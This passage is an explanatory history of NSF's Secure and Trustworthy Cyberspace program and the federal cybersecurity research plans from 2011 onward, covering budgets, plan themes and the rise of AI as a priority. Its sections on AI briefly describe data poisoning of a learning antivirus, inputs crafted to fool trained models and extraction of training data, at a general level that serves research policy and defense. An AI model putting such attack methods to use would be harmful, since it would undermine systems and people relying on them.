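# The NSF Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program and the federal cybersecurity research plans, 2011 to 2026

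## Who writes the plans and what SaTC is

The Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program (SaTC) funds university research on cybersecurity and privacy. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the U.S. federal agency for basic research across the sciences, has run it since fiscal year 2012. (A U.S. fiscal year, or FY, begins on October 1 of the previous calendar year.) Research topics include cryptography that could withstand quantum computers, software that keeps working under attack, and the motives and habits of attackers, defenders and ordinary users.

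The federal government published strategic plans for cybersecurity research in 2011, 2016, 2019 and 2023. They cover the whole government, from NSF to the National Security Agency. NSF told Congress that SaTC aligned with the 2011 plan, and later that it aligned with the 2019 plan. How much this alignment matters depends on what a plan can require an agency to do and on how SaTC awards its money.

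### How a plan comes about

The plans come from the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) in the White House, but the agencies that fund the research draft them. The executive branch coordinates science policy through the NSTC's committees, subcommittees and working groups. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress set up in 1976 to advise the president, leads coordination between agencies and helps the White House budget office review federal research spending each year.

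For computing, an NSTC subcommittee guides the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), a multi-agency program that dates to the High Performance Computing Act of 1991. The next level down is a cybersecurity working group. It developed the 2019 plan, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *FY 2023 Federal Cybersecurity R&D Strategic Plan Implementation Roadmap* (2022).

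While preparing a new plan, the government asks for public comments in the Federal Register, its official journal. The finished plan then goes to Congress. NITRD's *Federal Cybersecurity Research and Development Strategic Plan*, a web page on the first three plans, describes two of these requests. For the 2016 plan, a steering group of senior agency officials asked the public for research objectives. For the 2019 plan, the working group asked for views on federal priorities.

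NSF co-chaired the steering group that sought comments for the 2016 plan, and it has a seat on the cybersecurity working group. The FY2017 edition of *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*, a chapter in NSF's yearly budget requests, describes both roles. Since NSF helped produce the plans it aligns SaTC with, a match between the program and a plan is weak evidence that the plan changed the program, because the program may just as well have shaped the plan.

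### What the 2014 Act requires, and what it leaves out

The 2011 plan came out before any law specifically required one. Congress added that requirement on December 18, 2014, in Section 201 of the *Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014*. Agency heads, working through the NSTC and NITRD, must write a strategic plan, base it on an assessment of cybersecurity risk, and update it every four years. They must also "build upon existing programs and plans", so the law comes close to requiring some resemblance between a plan and a program like SaTC.

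Congress suggested ten objectives, including building complex software that is secure when first deployed, checking that hardware and software from outside suppliers do only what they should, tracing the origin of a message sent over the internet, and dealing with insider threats. None mentions AI or machine learning, though the agencies may add other objectives.

A plan must set near-term, mid-term and long-term research objectives and explain how the near-term ones complement what companies are already doing. It must also describe how results will reach practical use and how academic researchers will get access to test facilities and data. The first plan under the Act was due within a year. The National Science and Technology Council's *Federal Cybersecurity Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) went to Congress with a letter dated February 5, 2016, seven weeks late.

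The same section calls for an implementation roadmap, updated yearly. For each major research objective, the roadmap must list the current year's funding and the agency it comes from, and estimate the funding needed over the following three years. It must also describe each agency's role, explain how the agencies will evaluate progress, and track current and completed projects.

But Section 4 of the Act authorizes no additional funds, so agencies have to carry out the law with the money they already have. Section 3 rules out any new regulatory authority. Both clauses are still in force in the U.S. Code.

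Section 3 is about power over others, but the wording of Section 201 matters more for the agencies themselves. Under Section 201, a plan's purpose is "to guide the overall direction" of federal research. Congress required agency heads to write the plan, update it and report on it, but not to fund any particular objective. The provisions on the plan contain no penalty for an agency that neglects an objective.

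The Act does link a plan to possible NSF grants in one place. NSF's director had a year to review whether researchers had enough cybersecurity test beds (facilities for trying out attacks and defenses) to meet the plan's research needs. If they did not, NSF was allowed but not required to award grants for more, using existing funds. When Congress wanted a definite commitment from NSF, it wrote one into the law: whatever a plan contains, the director "shall support" research on bringing secure programming into computer science courses.

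### SaTC's row in the FY2023 roadmap

The FY2023 roadmap, from November 2022, is a table with a row for each program and ten columns taken from the 2019 plan. Four columns are for kinds of defense (deter, protect, detect and respond) and six are for priority areas, including AI. An X means that the program contributes to that part of the plan.

NSF has two rows, and the one for SaTC has an X in all ten columns. The X under AI is there because the 2019 plan made AI a priority area and SaTC had grants related to it. SaTC was already seven years old when the plan came out, and the X did not require a new program, a new call for proposals or new funding.

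The SaTC row also carries very little information. According to the roadmap, SaTC consisted of some 1,000 active grants, all of which share this one row. A program that spent one percent of its budget on AI would get the same X as one that spent half. Some other rows are much narrower and more informative. For example, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, has one called "Active Social Engineering Defense", with marks only under deter and AI.

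The table gives no dollar figures, although the Act asks for funding by objective, and it does not explain how anyone will evaluate progress. The National Science and Technology Council cautions that the list is not exhaustive and that the programs differ substantially in size. The roadmap is useful as a directory of who works on what, but it cannot show whether the 2019 plan changed SaTC's funding.

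A plan can still influence SaTC if NSF staff choose to write its priorities into their next call for proposals. In the FY2023 edition of its SaTC chapter, NSF promised Congress a revised call in line with the 2019 plan. Any influence a plan had this way would appear in the calls themselves.

### How SaTC awards grants

Such a call, which NSF terms a solicitation, describes the topics of interest, the grant sizes and the rules. Researchers propose their own projects, expert panels review the proposals, and NSF decides which to fund. NSF can use a solicitation to invite work on a subject, but it can fund that work only if researchers submit good proposals.

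Several NSF directorates, the large divisions that each cover a group of sciences, run SaTC together. The computing directorate leads, and its long-standing partners are the directorates for education; engineering; mathematical and physical sciences; and social, behavioral and economic sciences. A working group of program directors, the NSF staff who oversee grants in a field, manages the program.

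SaTC funded 61 proposals from its first solicitation, according to NSF's FY2014 edition of the chapter. The following year's awards included 34 small projects, 13 medium projects, three very large "Frontier" projects, 13 awards to early-career faculty and five workshops, according to the FY2015 edition. In FY2015 the program added a "Large" category, with awards of up to $3 million for up to five years.

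NSF expects to spend $60 million under the current, smaller solicitation, NSF 25-515, in grants of between $50,000 and $1.2 million. Researchers may apply at any time, and the next target date is January 25, 2027. NSF limits "seedling" proposals, which cover special topics, to $300,000 and two years. The program no longer takes education proposals. NSF announced a pause in July 2025 and now refers those applicants to other programs.

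### The solicitation and the investment

NSF also used the name SaTC in its budget requests for an "NSF-wide investment", a total of cybersecurity spending across the directorates. This investment is larger than the solicitation, so people who quote a budget for SaTC usually need to say which of the two they mean.

In FY2012 the investment came to $113.37 million. The education directorate, which did not join the solicitation until the next year, contributed $44.98 million, or 40 percent. Most of its contribution was CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service, which pays for students' cybersecurity degrees in return for government work. The engineering directorate, which was also not yet part of the solicitation, contributed $5 million. The three directorates that issued the solicitation contributed the remaining $63.39 million.

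The table gives the investment in millions of dollars. The remainder of each total comes from the three smaller partners.

| Fiscal year | Type of figure | Total | Computing | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Actual | 113.37 | 58.89 | 44.98 |
| 2013 | Actual | 108.01 | 59.00 | 41.26 |
| 2014 | Estimate | 124.75 | 70.00 | 45.00 |
| 2015 | Actual | 124.71 | 70.56 | 45.04 |
| 2016 | Estimate | 129.75 | 70.50 | 50.00 |
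| 2017 | Request | 149.75 | 70.50 | 70.00 |
| 2021 | Actual | 139.31 | 70.81 | 59.99 |
| 2023 | Request | 159.31 | 75.81 | 75.00 |

Actual spending can differ widely from the request. For FY2015, NSF requested $99.75 million and spent $124.71 million, mostly because the education share was $45 million instead of the requested $25 million.

The growth since then is also largely in education. The total rose by $34.6 million between actual spending in FY2015 and the request for FY2023, and education accounts for almost $30 million of that. The whole $20 million increase that NSF requested for FY2017 was for education. The computing directorate, which supplies most of the research money, contributed $70.56 million in FY2015 and $70.81 million in FY2021, a decrease after inflation. Two new plans came out between those years, but they did not bring SaTC's research side more money. The topics the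 directorate funded may have changed a good deal, but totals by directorate don't show whether they did.

NSF's more recent budget requests contain less information about SaTC. The summary of priorities in the FY2026 request has lines for AI and NITRD but not for SaTC. The newest request, *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), still lists SaTC among NSF-wide investments but has no SaTC chapter and gives no SaTC total in its summary tables.

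NSF proposes to cut the computing directorate from $932.72 million in FY2025 to $346.27 million, and the CyberCorps scholarships from $72.05 million to $21.71 million. It would also close the social, behavioral and economic sciences directorate, which put about $4 million into SaTC in every year of the table. Congress has lately ignored proposals of this kind. For FY2026, the administration asked for $3.9 billion for all of NSF, and Congress appropriated $8.75 billion. Congress's yearly appropriations set the limit on SaTC's spending.

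### Three roles for AI

AI matters to cybersecurity research in three different ways, and federal documents do not always keep them apart.

One is AI as a defensive tool, where machine learning helps detect, prevent or respond to attacks. A program might learn what normal traffic on a company's network looks like and raise an alarm when a computer starts sending out files at night. The FY2023 roadmap includes a Defense Department project that uses machine learning to spot anomalies in the wireless traffic of internet-connected devices.

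Securing AI systems is a separate problem, because the AI itself is the target. Someone might put a few stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car's vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign. Researchers call the study of such attacks and the defenses against them adversarial machine learning. In its FY2023 request, NSF listed it among the increasingly sophisticated attacks that SaTC projects should guard against.

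Attackers can also use AI to find weaknesses, write malicious code or deceive people. A criminal might clone a manager's voice and phone the accounts department to ask for an urgent transfer. The same FY2023 request made detecting deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video) a SaTC emphasis.

A single project can involve more than one of these roles. A deepfake detector that runs on machine learning uses AI to defend against attackers' AI, and it needs securing itself if forgers learn to fool it. The roadmap has only one column for AI, so the X in SaTC's row could stand for any or all of the three roles.

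## The 2011 plan and the start of SaTC

NITRD's *Trustworthy Cyberspace* (2011), the first of the four plans, came out on December 6, 2011, a few weeks after NSF opened the Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program. Given those dates, the program probably did not take its name from the plan, despite the similarity. The two do share a history that goes back to a White House review in 2009.

### From the 2009 review to the plan

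Soon after taking office, Barack Obama ordered a study of federal cybersecurity policy. The report that came out of it, the *Cyberspace Policy Review*, called on agencies to look for research priorities that would "change the game", as Obama's technology advisers Aneesh Chopra and Howard Schmidt wrote in the White House's *Federal Cybersecurity R&D Strategic Plan Released*. Officials thought attackers had the advantage, because attacks were cheap and defenders spent their time patching one weakness after another.

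In August 2009 about 150 invited researchers and engineers met at the National Cyber Leap Year Summit to discuss five ideas. Two were moving-target defense, with the slogan "attacks only work once if at all", and cyber economics, with the slogan "crime doesn't pay". The other three were tracing where data comes from, building trust into hardware, and diagnosing network attacks while they are under way.

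In NITRD's *Cybersecurity Game-Change Research & Development Recommendations* (2010), the interagency cybersecurity working group reduced the five ideas to three themes: moving target, tailored trustworthy spaces and cyber economic incentives. It set milestones for each theme for the next 18 months, 36 months and the long term. The group wanted to influence funding decisions for FY2012, SaTC's first year. NSF was a member, so its staff had these themes more than a year before the first SaTC solicitation.

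On May 25, 2011, officials presented a draft of the plan at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference on computer security. Slides from the talk (NITRD, 2011) list designed-in security as a new, fourth theme. One of the presenters was Carl Landwehr, who directed NSF's Trustworthy Computing program, the predecessor of SaTC. The White House released the finished plan that December, and Gianchandani (2011) reported it to computing researchers the same day in *White House Unveils Cybesecurity R&D Roadmap*.

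### The four thrusts and the four themes

The plan has four main parts, or "thrusts":

- Inducing change: removing the underlying causes of insecurity. The four themes belong to this thrust.
- Developing scientific foundations: giving security research testable hypotheses, repeatable experiments and agreed measurements.
- Maximizing research impact: cooperation between agencies, companies and other countries, and support for national priorities such as electronic health records.
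- Accelerating transition to practice: getting research prototypes into everyday use.

Officials chose broad themes over a list of hard problems. Themes describe a shared goal and leave researchers free to think independently, according to the government slides *US Federal Cyber Security Research Program*. But much security research fits at least one theme, so an agency can easily show that it is following the plan. NITRD's *Report on Implementing the Federal Cybersecurity Research and Development Strategy* (2014) includes examples of all four themes.

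Most computer systems change slowly and closely resemble one another, so attackers can study them at leisure, and an attack that works on one machine often works on many. Moving-target systems address this by changing constantly, so that what an attacker learns about them is soon of little use. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed ARCSYNE, which keeps switching the network addresses of the computers it protects. The Department of Homeland Security then paid for a faster version, which was supposed to change addresses at least ten times a second. In an early Defense Department experiment, ARCSYNE greatly increased the time and work needed for a successful attack, though the department had so far tried only simple scenarios.

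The idea behind tailored trustworthy spaces is that no single set of security rules suits everything people do online. Someone looking up an illness may want to stay anonymous, while a tax office has to know whose return it is receiving. NITRD gave both as use cases in 2010. In a tailored space, the participants would agree on rules for their task and could verify that the system enforced them. NSF paid researchers at Carnegie Mellon University to work on such rules for medical records. Those rules are harder to enforce than ordinary access controls because they often restrict what people may do with the data later and can vary from state to state.

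Designed-in security means building software without exploitable flaws from the start. In the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program, engineers write a mathematical specification of what a system must do, and a tool generates code from it semi-automatically. The agency also wanted a tool that would produce a computer-checkable proof that the code meets the specification. A major difficulty is combining the proofs for separate components into a proof for the whole system.

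Research on cyber economic incentives approaches insecurity as a problem of costs and rewards. The working group argued in 2010 that solutions already existed for many threats from casual attackers, but that few people used them because they had little incentive to. Companies could not show what more spending would buy because there was no sound way to measure a system's security. The Office of Naval Research funded a study of the underground economy behind botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely.

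### Did the plan give SaTC its name?

NSF published its first SaTC solicitation, NSF 12-503, before the plan came out. The Computing Community Consortium (2011), which promotes computing research, told readers about a December 2 webinar on the new program and wrote that NSF had launched SaTC the month before. The program therefore had its name by November at the latest.

In the solicitation, NSF traces SaTC to Trustworthy Computing, a program of its computing directorate. NSF extended that program to the social sciences, mathematics and the physical sciences, and its Office of Cyberinfrastructure. Trustworthy Computing had followed Cyber Trust, so NSF was using "trust" in the names of its security programs well before the 2011 plan. The program description in NSF 12-503 does not cite the plan or explain the new name.

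The new word, "cyberspace", may have come from the interagency work, since the 2010 recommendations already used the phrase "trustworthy cyberspace". NSF 12-503 and Chopra and Schmidt's announcement of the plan both use a longer phrase, "a more secure and trustworthy cyberspace", and NSF used it first.

NSF staff knew the draft plan, so they could have taken the name from it. But NITRD lists the May 2011 presentation as "Federal Cybersecurity Research and Development Program: Strategic Plan", without the words "Trustworthy Cyberspace". The plan may not have had its final title by then, and that title could have come from the NSF program's name instead. The simplest explanation is that the same group of officials worked on both documents and used the same vocabulary.

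The overlap goes beyond the name. NSF 12-503 never lists the plan's four themes, but it invites work on all of them:

| Theme in the plan | Wording in NSF 12-503 |
|---|---|
| Designed-in security | "design into components and systems desired security and privacy properties" |
| Tailored trustworthy spaces | "tailored to meet a wide range of technical and policy requirements" |
| Moving target | "raising attacker costs by incorporating diversity and change into systems" |
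| Cyber economic incentives | "design of incentives, markets or institutions" |

The moving-target wording is the strongest evidence. NSF adds that moving-target systems must remain manageable, which was also one of the working group's goals in 2010. The match on designed-in security is weaker evidence, because computer scientists had been trying to design secure systems since the 1960s.

The solicitation also has a section called "Transition to Practice", almost the same name as the plan's fourth thrust. Projects in this category had to release their software under an open-source license. Other researchers could ask for extra money to put their results to use, up to $167,000 for a small project and $400,000 for a medium one.

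SaTC's first solicitation already contained the plan's main ideas, although it came out before the plan was published. NSF cited the plan later, in its FY2013 budget request and in NSF 12-596, which replaced NSF 12-503 in September 2012.

### The first awards, sorted by theme

In NSF 12-503, NSF expected to make up to 64 awards in FY2012, worth up to $50 million in all: 50 small projects, 12 medium ones and two Frontier projects of up to $10 million each. In November 2012 Marzullo, the head of NSF's computer and network systems division, presented the results to SaTC grant holders. *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) and Federal Cybersecurity Strategic Plan* (Marzullo, 2012) lists 34 small awards, 28 medium and two Frontier. These also total 64, but include more than twice the expected number of medium awards. The presentation also lists seven awards to early-career faculty and 13 EAGER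 grants, which NSF gives for exploratory work.

The counts of these awards differ. Marzullo's slides give a total of 83 proposals, or 56 projects, though his categories add up to 84. NSF's FY2014 budget request gives 61 proposals. Most of the difference between 83 and 61 probably comes from the 20 early-career and EAGER awards, since the solicitation offered neither type. Marzullo's 83 is the better total to compare with the plan's themes because he sorted the awards by theme in the same talk.

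NITRD later published award counts for three of the themes: 35 for scientific foundations, 21 for tailored trustworthy spaces and 18 for cyber economic incentives. Some awards probably counted under more than one heading. Otherwise, only nine of the 83 would be left for designed-in security, moving target, research impact and transition to practice combined. That seems too few, because the medium awards alone included a formally verified web browser, a way to run trustworthy programs on an untrustworthy operating system, and two transition projects.

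NSF told applicants to begin their titles with an abbreviation for one of the program's own three perspectives: trustworthy computing, social and economic science, or transition to practice. Applicants did not have to choose a theme, and NSF seems to have sorted the awards by theme later. The figures show that the themes describe SaTC's grants fairly well, but they can't show that researchers or reviewers had the plan in mind.

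Much of the work under scientific foundations was theoretical cryptography, a standard subject for a security program. The 18 awards on economic incentives are more likely to reflect outside influence. Trustworthy Computing had belonged to the computing directorate, and NSF brought in the social sciences when it created SaTC. The new awards included studies of the malware economy and of how to deter attackers, and one of the two Frontier projects covered the social and economic side of security. If the interagency work led NSF to add the social sciences, it did so through the 2010 recommendations, which had proposed the economic theme with FY2012 in view.

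### The government's own assessment

NITRD reviewed progress on the plan in June 2014 and found that the agencies' research matched it well, with "relatively few gaps and little overlap". SaTC, which by then had about 650 active awards, was funding research on all four thrusts.

This was largely the agencies' assessment of themselves. Farnam Jahanian, who signed the opening letter praising their "vigorous response", headed the NSF directorate that leads SaTC. Several programs in the review are also older than the plan. The botnet study began in FY2009. In June 2010, DARPA announced one of the main moving-target programs, which tries to give computers something like an immune system. NITRD wrote that agencies had adapted existing programs as well as starting new ones, but it did not estimate how much of this research they would have funded without a plan.

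The review found some weak spots. NITRD wanted more research on economic incentives, where only NSF and the Department of Homeland Security had broad programs, and proposed two new priorities. The first was the security of cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment. Office security tools may not suit a power plant, where keeping the controls working often matters more than keeping data secret. The second was privacy, for which no agency had primary responsibility.

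SaTC was already working in both areas before the proposed change to federal priorities. Marzullo's list of topics for FY2012 includes medical devices, the smart grid and data privacy. The second Frontier project, at Harvard University, developed privacy tools for sharing research data. The engineering directorate joined the program in FY2013 with a focus on cyber-physical systems. NITRD saw little need to revise the four thrusts at that point, and the 2016 plan built on them.

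### Little about machine learning

AI was not one of the plan's thrusts or themes. The terms "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the 2010 recommendations, the program description of NSF 12-503, or the 2014 review, even though the review covers a dozen agencies and dozens of projects.

Related techniques appear under other names. One FY2012 SaTC project was on network defenses that learn what "normal" behavior looks like wherever they are installed. The Office of Naval Research listed "machine intelligence" and "machine reasoning" as subjects of a program on computers that repair themselves, and its botnet researchers used natural-language processing to study criminals' messages.

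Biology was a more common model for adaptive defenses at the time. NSF, DARPA and the Department of Homeland Security funded work based on immune systems, genetic algorithms or the behavior of social insects. The Department of Energy had "Digital Ants", small programs that leave a trail that attracts other ants when they find something suspicious. Its researchers had run the system on up to 20,000 machines.

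All of these projects use AI for defense, if they count as AI at all. The 2014 review includes no research on protecting AI systems from attack and does not mention attackers using AI.

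## How AI became a priority in the 2016 and 2019 plans

The term "machine learning" appears twice in the 2016 plan, and "artificial intelligence" does not appear. In the 2019 plan, AI is the first of six priority areas. SaTC's list of research topics also shifted toward AI, but probably at least two months before the 2019 plan came out.

### Four kinds of defense

In the 2016 plan, NITRD organized research around four "defensive elements":

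- Deter: make attacks more expensive, less rewarding and riskier, partly by working out who is behind them.
- Protect: build systems that resist attack, with fewer flaws and better access controls and encryption.
- Detect: notice attacks while they are under way. According to a 2015 industry report that NITRD cited, intruders typically spent about six months inside a network before anyone found them.
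- Adapt: keep essential services running during an attack, recover, and adjust so that similar attacks fail in future.

All four elements rest on six "critical dependencies". Scientific foundations and transition to practice came from the 2011 plan, and the other four are risk management, human aspects, workforce development and research infrastructure. NSF quoted this list in SaTC solicitations for years afterward.

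The plan's main new demand was for evidence that defenses work. NITRD complained that organizations often impose security controls on unwilling users without proof that the controls are effective. It wanted researchers to show that a defense achieves its purpose and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Multi-factor authentication, where users need a code or a token as well as a password, met the first requirement but did badly on the second, because most users had rejected it as too cumbersome. NITRD defined evidence loosely, accepting expert opinion as well as measurements and mathematical proofs.

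### Two objectives in numbers

Each element has near-term, mid-term and long-term objectives, due by 2019, 2023 and 2031 respectively, counting from February 2016. NITRD described the objectives as concrete and measurable, but only four of the 21 include a numerical target, all in the protect element.

Two of the four concern software defects. Commercial software had roughly one defect per thousand lines of code. New analysis tools were supposed to cut that to one per ten thousand lines by 2023, and by 2031 programmers were to have tools for writing software with one per hundred thousand. The software could take at most 10 percent longer to write and run at most 10 percent slower. This was ambitious because formal methods, which use automated reasoning to check code, could then handle programs of only tens of thousands of lines.

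Software could meet the target and still be easy to break into, because a single small defect can expose a system to attackers. NITRD wrote that only some defects create vulnerabilities, but it used "defect" and "vulnerability" almost interchangeably in the objectives.

Another objective was to verify by 2023, with 98 percent accuracy, that software and firmware are genuine. If 100 out of every 100,000 software packages were fake, a tool that was right 98 percent of the time on both fake and genuine packages would catch 98 of the fakes but also reject 1,998 genuine packages, so about 95 percent of its alarms would be false. A tool that approved everything would be 99.9 percent accurate and catch no fakes. The objective does not specify how common fakes are or which kind of error matters more, so the 98 percent figure is little help in judging whether a tool is useful.

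### Machine learning in 2016

Both mentions of machine learning are about the security of AI systems. NITRD warned in the chapter on the adapt element that attackers might exploit autonomous systems and the machine learning behind them. It also listed the manipulation of machine-learning algorithms, in a chapter on emerging technologies, as a research challenge for autonomous systems such as self-driving vehicles. The executive summary, the appendices and the 21 objectives do not cover the subject.

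The plan also includes AI as a defensive tool, but under the name of data analytics. Many detection tools looked for signatures, the known patterns of earlier attacks, and missed new kinds of attack. NITRD hoped that mining large volumes of network logs would help. One mid-term objective was to use data analytics to tell malicious activity from authorized behavior, with few false alarms and few missed attacks. Machine learning is an obvious way to attempt this, so the plan left room for more AI research than its wording suggests.

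The plan does not discuss attackers' use of AI. It does cover their use of automated tools to find software flaws, but these are conventional testing programs that feed software unexpected inputs or analyze its code.

### What changed in 2019

The 2019 plan, published that December, kept the four elements and the demand for evidence. NITRD broadened "adapt" and renamed it "respond", which includes adapting and recovering but also countering an attack by exposing, disrupting or blocking it. NITRD limited this to defense and excluded research on offensive operations from the plan.

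The 2019 plan kept five of the 2016 plan's six critical dependencies and moved the sixth, workforce development, to a new list of six priority areas. The other five areas were AI, quantum information science, digital infrastructure (including 5G networks and internet-connected devices), privacy, and secure hardware and software.

In the 2019 plan, NITRD repeated, almost word for word, the 2016 warning about attackers exploiting machine learning, and added that research is needed to prevent this.

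The new AI section begins with four problems:

- AI works at a speed and scale that people cannot match. Attackers who use it could gain a growing advantage unless defenders use it too.
- People often cannot understand or predict what an AI system will do, which is a problem if they rely on it to judge threats or allocate resources.
- Machine-learning systems have weaknesses of their own.
- Researchers do not know how to measure how much security an AI-based defense provides. This is the 2016 demand for evidence, applied to AI.

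An antivirus program that learns from examples illustrates the weaknesses. An attacker could slip mislabeled files into the training data so that the program learns to ignore a certain kind of malware (data poisoning). An attacker could also alter a malicious file just enough for the trained program to classify it as harmless. Other attacks extract information about the model or its training data. If a hospital trained a model on patient records, for example, outsiders might learn about the patients by querying the model.

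### The AI goals by role

NITRD grouped its AI research goals into four bullet points, most of which combine several tasks. The table sorts them by the role AI plays.

| Research goals in the 2019 plan | Role of AI |
|---|---|
| Simulate how attackers and defenders would act around particular AI systems, to avoid an endless cycle of attack and defense | All three roles |
| Find uses for AI beyond detecting malware and intrusions; coordinate AI-based defenses automatically | Defensive tool |
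| Study how AI systems behave, including with people; check and interpret their results; trace where the results came from | Mostly general reliability, with some bearing on the security of AI systems |
| Understand attacks on machine learning; verify its robustness; protect training data and computation from tampering; look for flaws in AI chips | Security of AI systems |
| Develop measures of security and trust for AI-based defenses | Defensive tool |
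| Preserve security, safety and privacy at every level of an AI system, from planning to execution | Security of AI systems |

The goals for the security of AI systems are the most specific. NITRD wanted formal methods that check machine-learning algorithms during training and in use, and cryptography that lets organizations train models on shared data without revealing sensitive information. The goals for defensive AI are vaguer. NITRD wanted uses "beyond malware and intrusion detection," the best-known ones, but didn't name any.

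Attackers' use of AI gets the least attention. It is prominent among the problems, as an argument for defensive AI, but only the goal about simulation touches on it. None of the AI goals covers automated phishing, AI-written malicious code or fabricated video.

### What happened to the targets

NITRD kept only one numerical target, software with less than one defect per hundred thousand lines, but dropped its deadline. It also removed the allowance for slower work and slower programs, asking for the same result with no loss of quality and no effect on cost or schedule. The target was stricter on paper, but without a deadline no one could be said to have missed it.

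NITRD improved the target in one respect by asking researchers to first establish what defect rates are achievable and how defects relate to vulnerabilities. The 2016 version lacked this step, which suggests that the original number had little research behind it.

The 2019 plan drops the interim target of one defect per ten thousand lines, the 98 percent accuracy target, and the goal of making security controls a hundred times better within ten years. It also drops most of the timelines, although the 2014 Act requires them, and gives a sequence from near term to long term only for parts of the respond element. The AI goals have no numbers or dates, so there is no agreed way to tell whether researchers have met them.

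The 2019 plan also does not update the defect rate or report progress on the earlier targets. Only the near-term objectives were due by then, and none of them included a number.

In January 2019, MITRE, a nonprofit company that runs research centers for the federal government, answered NITRD's request for public comments on the 2016 plan (MITRE, 2019). It found less progress than researchers might have expected, which it blamed partly on the lack of agreed cybersecurity metrics. MITRE had seen no evidence that the plan's first recommendation, to prioritize basic and long-term research, had significantly affected federal research plans. It also noted that agencies had written new cybersecurity strategies since 2016, but apparently in isolation from one another.

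MITRE was judging the plan's five general recommendations, not the numerical objectives, and it offered impressions more than data. It also had an interest in the conclusion, because it proposed a larger national research effort and one of the few successes it named was a cybersecurity center that it operates. But it worked closely with many of the agencies concerned and was in a good position to notice a large shift in their research.

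### Where the AI priority came from

In the same comments, MITRE called AI "the most promising, and potentially overhyped, of the new technology areas". It saw three main uses in cybersecurity. AI could classify files or network traffic as safe or malicious, which some commercial antivirus products already did. It could plan, for instance by choosing how to respond to an attack, using methods like those that had learned to play Go and complex video games. It could also generate content such as software patches or realistic data for experiments. MITRE wanted more research on using AI for defense and on defending AI systems, with test platforms on the scale of a city.

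The public comments probably did not put AI on the agenda, even though they resemble the 2019 plan. Officials had already included a question in their November 2018 request for comments about preparing students and workers for the effects of AI, quantum computing and the Internet of Things on cybersecurity.

White House policy is a more direct source of the AI priority. NITRD wrote that the priority areas were meant to advance the 2018 National Cyber Strategy and the administration's memorandum on research priorities for the FY2021 budget. The priorities NITRD drew from these documents included leadership in AI and quantum information science. In February 2019 the president had also signed an executive order on AI, whose aims included technical standards to make AI less vulnerable to cyberattacks.

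The government also had a national plan for AI research. It was first published in October 2016, eight months after the cybersecurity plan, and updated in 2019 and 2023. One of its strategies concerns the safety and security of AI systems. The security of AI was therefore already part of federal research policy when the 2019 cybersecurity plan took it up, and that plan cites the 2019 edition of the AI plan in its AI section.

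The technical detail may have come more from a workshop that NITRD's working groups on AI and cybersecurity held at the University of Maryland on June 4–6, 2019. Vanderbilt University's *Final Report* (2020) includes the workshop's agenda, participant list and findings. One day had sessions on "AI for Security" and "Security of AI", and the workshop's aims also included defenses against attackers who use AI. It covered all three roles six months before the plan came out.

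The participants thought AI could shorten some defensive work, such as finding flaws in code or writing a patch, from days or weeks to seconds. They also explained why AI systems are hard to secure. A system may have one component that recognizes objects and another that decides what to do. Attackers can corrupt the training of the first and break into the second by ordinary hacking, and a recognition error can cause a sound decision component to do the wrong thing. Engineers therefore have to verify the components separately and together. The 2019 plan also calls for formal verification.

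Six people at the workshop were also in the group that drafted the plan. Participants wrote a first draft of their findings at the workshop, so the ideas were available to that group even though the full report did not appear until June 2020. The workshop therefore likely had some influence on the plan. However, the White House documents match the AI priority so closely that the plan would probably have included it without a workshop.

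### SaTC added AI first

If SaTC had followed the plans, AI should have entered its solicitations after December 2019. NSF 18-572, the solicitation for FY2019, did not name AI or machine learning among its research topics. The nearest topic was "Data Science", which covered using data analytics to predict and improve security, and storing and publishing data securely. Researchers could still propose work on machine learning, because the list was explicitly not exhaustive and the intrusion detection topic included attacks on datasets and algorithms.

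In the next solicitation, NSF 19-603, NSF renamed the topic "Data Science, Machine Learning (ML), and Artificial Intelligence (AI)" and greatly expanded it. NSF invited work on poisoned training data, inputs designed to fool a trained model, and attacks that reveal a model's structure or training data, as well as ways to audit and verify AI systems. Most of the topic concerns the security of AI systems, but it also covers using data to detect and reduce security risks. Under a separate heading, NSF asked for ways to detect manipulated text, audio, images and video but did not specifically mention forgeries made with AI.

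NSF numbers its solicitations by fiscal year, so NSF 19-603 should date from September 2019 at the latest, before the 2019 plan. The solicitation also links to the 2016 plan as the current one. The 2016 plan is unlikely to explain the new topic, since machine learning is only a small part of it.

The new topic did not come with a larger budget. NSF expected to spend $68 million a year under NSF 18-572. It expected to spend the same total under NSF 19-603 and a separate solicitation for Frontier projects, with $53 million for the first and $15 million for the second. Work on AI had to compete with cryptography, hardware security and the other topics for the same money.

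The solicitation and the 2019 plan both cover attacks during training and in use, attacks that extract private information, and formal methods for checking models. The likeliest reason for the overlap is that some of the same people worked on both. Seven of the 22 people in the plan's drafting group came from NSF, and six of those seven are listed as SaTC contacts in NSF 18-572. The seventh, Jeremy Epstein, co-chaired the interagency cybersecurity working group and had also helped write the 2016 plan. Two SaTC program directors, Victor Piotrowski and Indrajit Ray, also attended the June workshop. Ideas could easily have passed from SaTC to the plan, or from the workshop to both.

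NSF's description of its alignment with the federal plans changed much more slowly than its topics. NSF 18-572 and NSF 19-603 stated that SaTC's goals were aligned with the federal plan and listed the six critical dependencies of 2016, which was correct at the time. NSF 21-500 replaced NSF 19-603 after the 2019 plan was published, but its synopsis contains the same list. The synopsis is archived under the program's present name, as the National Science Foundation's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*. It presents the six areas as those of the federal plan, although workforce development was no longer one of the dependencies, and it does not mention the six new priority areas.

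The old list was still roughly right, since all six subjects had a place in the 2019 plan. But NSF copied the passage almost word for word from one solicitation to the next, so its statement that it aligned with the new plan is poor evidence that the plan had changed anything.

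## The 2023 plan and SaTC since then

NITRD published the fourth plan in December 2023. AI was a priority area in the 2019 plan, but the 2023 plan instead covers it in its own section as an "application scenario". NSF has since relaunched its program as SaTC 2.0, with AI as one of five main topics.

### Five priority areas and three scenarios

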